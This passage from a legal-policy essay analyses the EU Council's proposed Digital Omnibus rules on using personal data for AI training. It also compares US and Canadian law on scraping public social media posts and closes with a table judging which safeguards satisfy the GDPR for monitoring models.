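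According to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, member states rejected the article on AI in their compromise text of April 2026, although the EU's data protection authorities had said they could accept it with safeguards. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, later included a version of the article in the position it announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

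According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Council's text would let companies process personal data to develop or operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, and people would keep the right to object. Training data could include sensitive data only incidentally. A company that found some would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties. The definition of personal data would stay the same, but under a new article, pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a third party who can't identify the person.

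The case for the change is that it would settle whether developers can rely on legitimate interests, as they already do and as the Cologne court accepted. Clear rules might also help small firms that can't afford years of litigation. Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, said the package would cut compliance costs and boost innovation (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Michael McGrath, the responsible European commissioner, insisted that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*).

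The privacy group noyb calls the article a "digital expropriation". In *AI* (2026), it argues that companies could use whatever people had typed into chats and social media over decades, including people who were never their customers. It thinks the main winners would be American technology companies, since few European firms have comparable data. It also dismisses the promised safeguards because the GDPR already requires them, which is fair. But noyb goes too far in describing the processing as automatically lawful, since the balancing test is part of legitimate interests and, as Cornelißen notes, would remain. The more realistic worry is that courts would apply the test less strictly once the law named AI as a legitimate purpose.

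In *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026), the digital-rights network EDRi objected to an earlier draft of the article on pseudonymised data, arguing that organisations would have to keep reclassifying the same dataset as it passed from one holder to the next. The article might change less for social media posts than its supporters hope, because most buyers could identify some of the posts' authors with a search engine.

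The changes would help general AI developers much more than makers of depression classifiers, who use sensitive data deliberately rather than incidentally. But the article covers operating AI as well as developing it, so an employer who scans applicants' posts for insults, for example, might also try to rely on it.

None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, though Germany objected mainly to other parts of the package. Talks between the Council, Parliament and Commission can start only when Parliament has its own position. McGrath hoped for one in the first quarter of 2027, but an adviser to a member of Parliament expected it to take longer. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament's talks had paused after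 a split in the largest party group.

### Public posts in American and Canadian law

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The federal health privacy law covers doctors, insurers and their contractors, so it does not apply to a company that infers an illness from Reddit posts. State laws, such as California's, mostly exempt information that people have made public themselves. A developer in Texas who scrapes public posts to train a depression classifier may therefore break no privacy statute.

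Platforms have had some success against scrapers in American courts, but they sue to protect their own interests. LinkedIn tried to stop a company called hiQ from scraping its public profiles. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that scraping public pages probably didn't violate the federal computer-crime law, but hiQ later lost because it had breached LinkedIn's terms. The people whose profiles hiQ copied were not parties to the case.

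American law offers monitored people some protection. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a company's inferences about a consumer can be personal information even if they come from public sources. Californians can therefore ask larger companies for the inferences these companies hold about them, though not always for the public posts behind them. The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which include criticising the government. It has an exception for authorised law enforcement and protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it does not cover student visa holders, whose posts the State Department reads.

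Defenders of the American approach usually appeal to free speech, an argument that has had some success in Canada, where the law defines "public" much more narrowly. Canada's federal law also exempts publicly available information, but a regulation limits the exemption to sources such as telephone directories, court records, newspapers and books. Federal and provincial regulators decided in 2021 that photographs on social media didn't qualify, so Clearview had needed consent to copy them. In 2025 an Alberta court upheld the province's order against Clearview because the company's purpose was unreasonable. But it also ruled that Alberta's similarly narrow exemption violated freedom of expression, because ordinary search engines would need consent too. The judge assessed the copying by its purpose, much as Nissenbaum's theory would.

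### Which safeguards are enough

The table applies the GDPR as it stands in December 2026 to a monitoring model trained on scraped posts.

| Safeguard | Rule it serves | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent from authors | Lawful basis; exception for sensitive data | Yes for the authors' own data, but not for third parties in their posts or for monitored people |
| Replacing usernames with codes | Data minimisation; security | No. Posts kept word for word are still personal data for almost everyone |
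| Obeying robots.txt and login walls | Reasonable expectations in the balancing test | No, but ignoring them may be enough to lose the balancing test |
| Notice on a website | Duty to inform | Only if contacting people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort |
| Opt-out form | Right to object | It supports legitimate interests, but can't stand in for consent |
| Filtering out sensitive posts | Prohibition on special category data | Possibly for a general model; useless for one built to detect illness or opinion |
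| Author-level differential privacy | Whether the model itself is personal data | It may make the model anonymous, but doesn't make the collection lawful |
| Approval by an ethics board | Safeguards for research | No. The research exception also needs a basis in law, and doesn't cover selling the model |
| Human review of flags | Limits on automated decisions | Only if the reviewer has the time and authority to disagree with the model |
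| Licence forbidding surveillance | Purpose limitation | No. It doesn't give the next operator a lawful basis, or stop one who ignores it |
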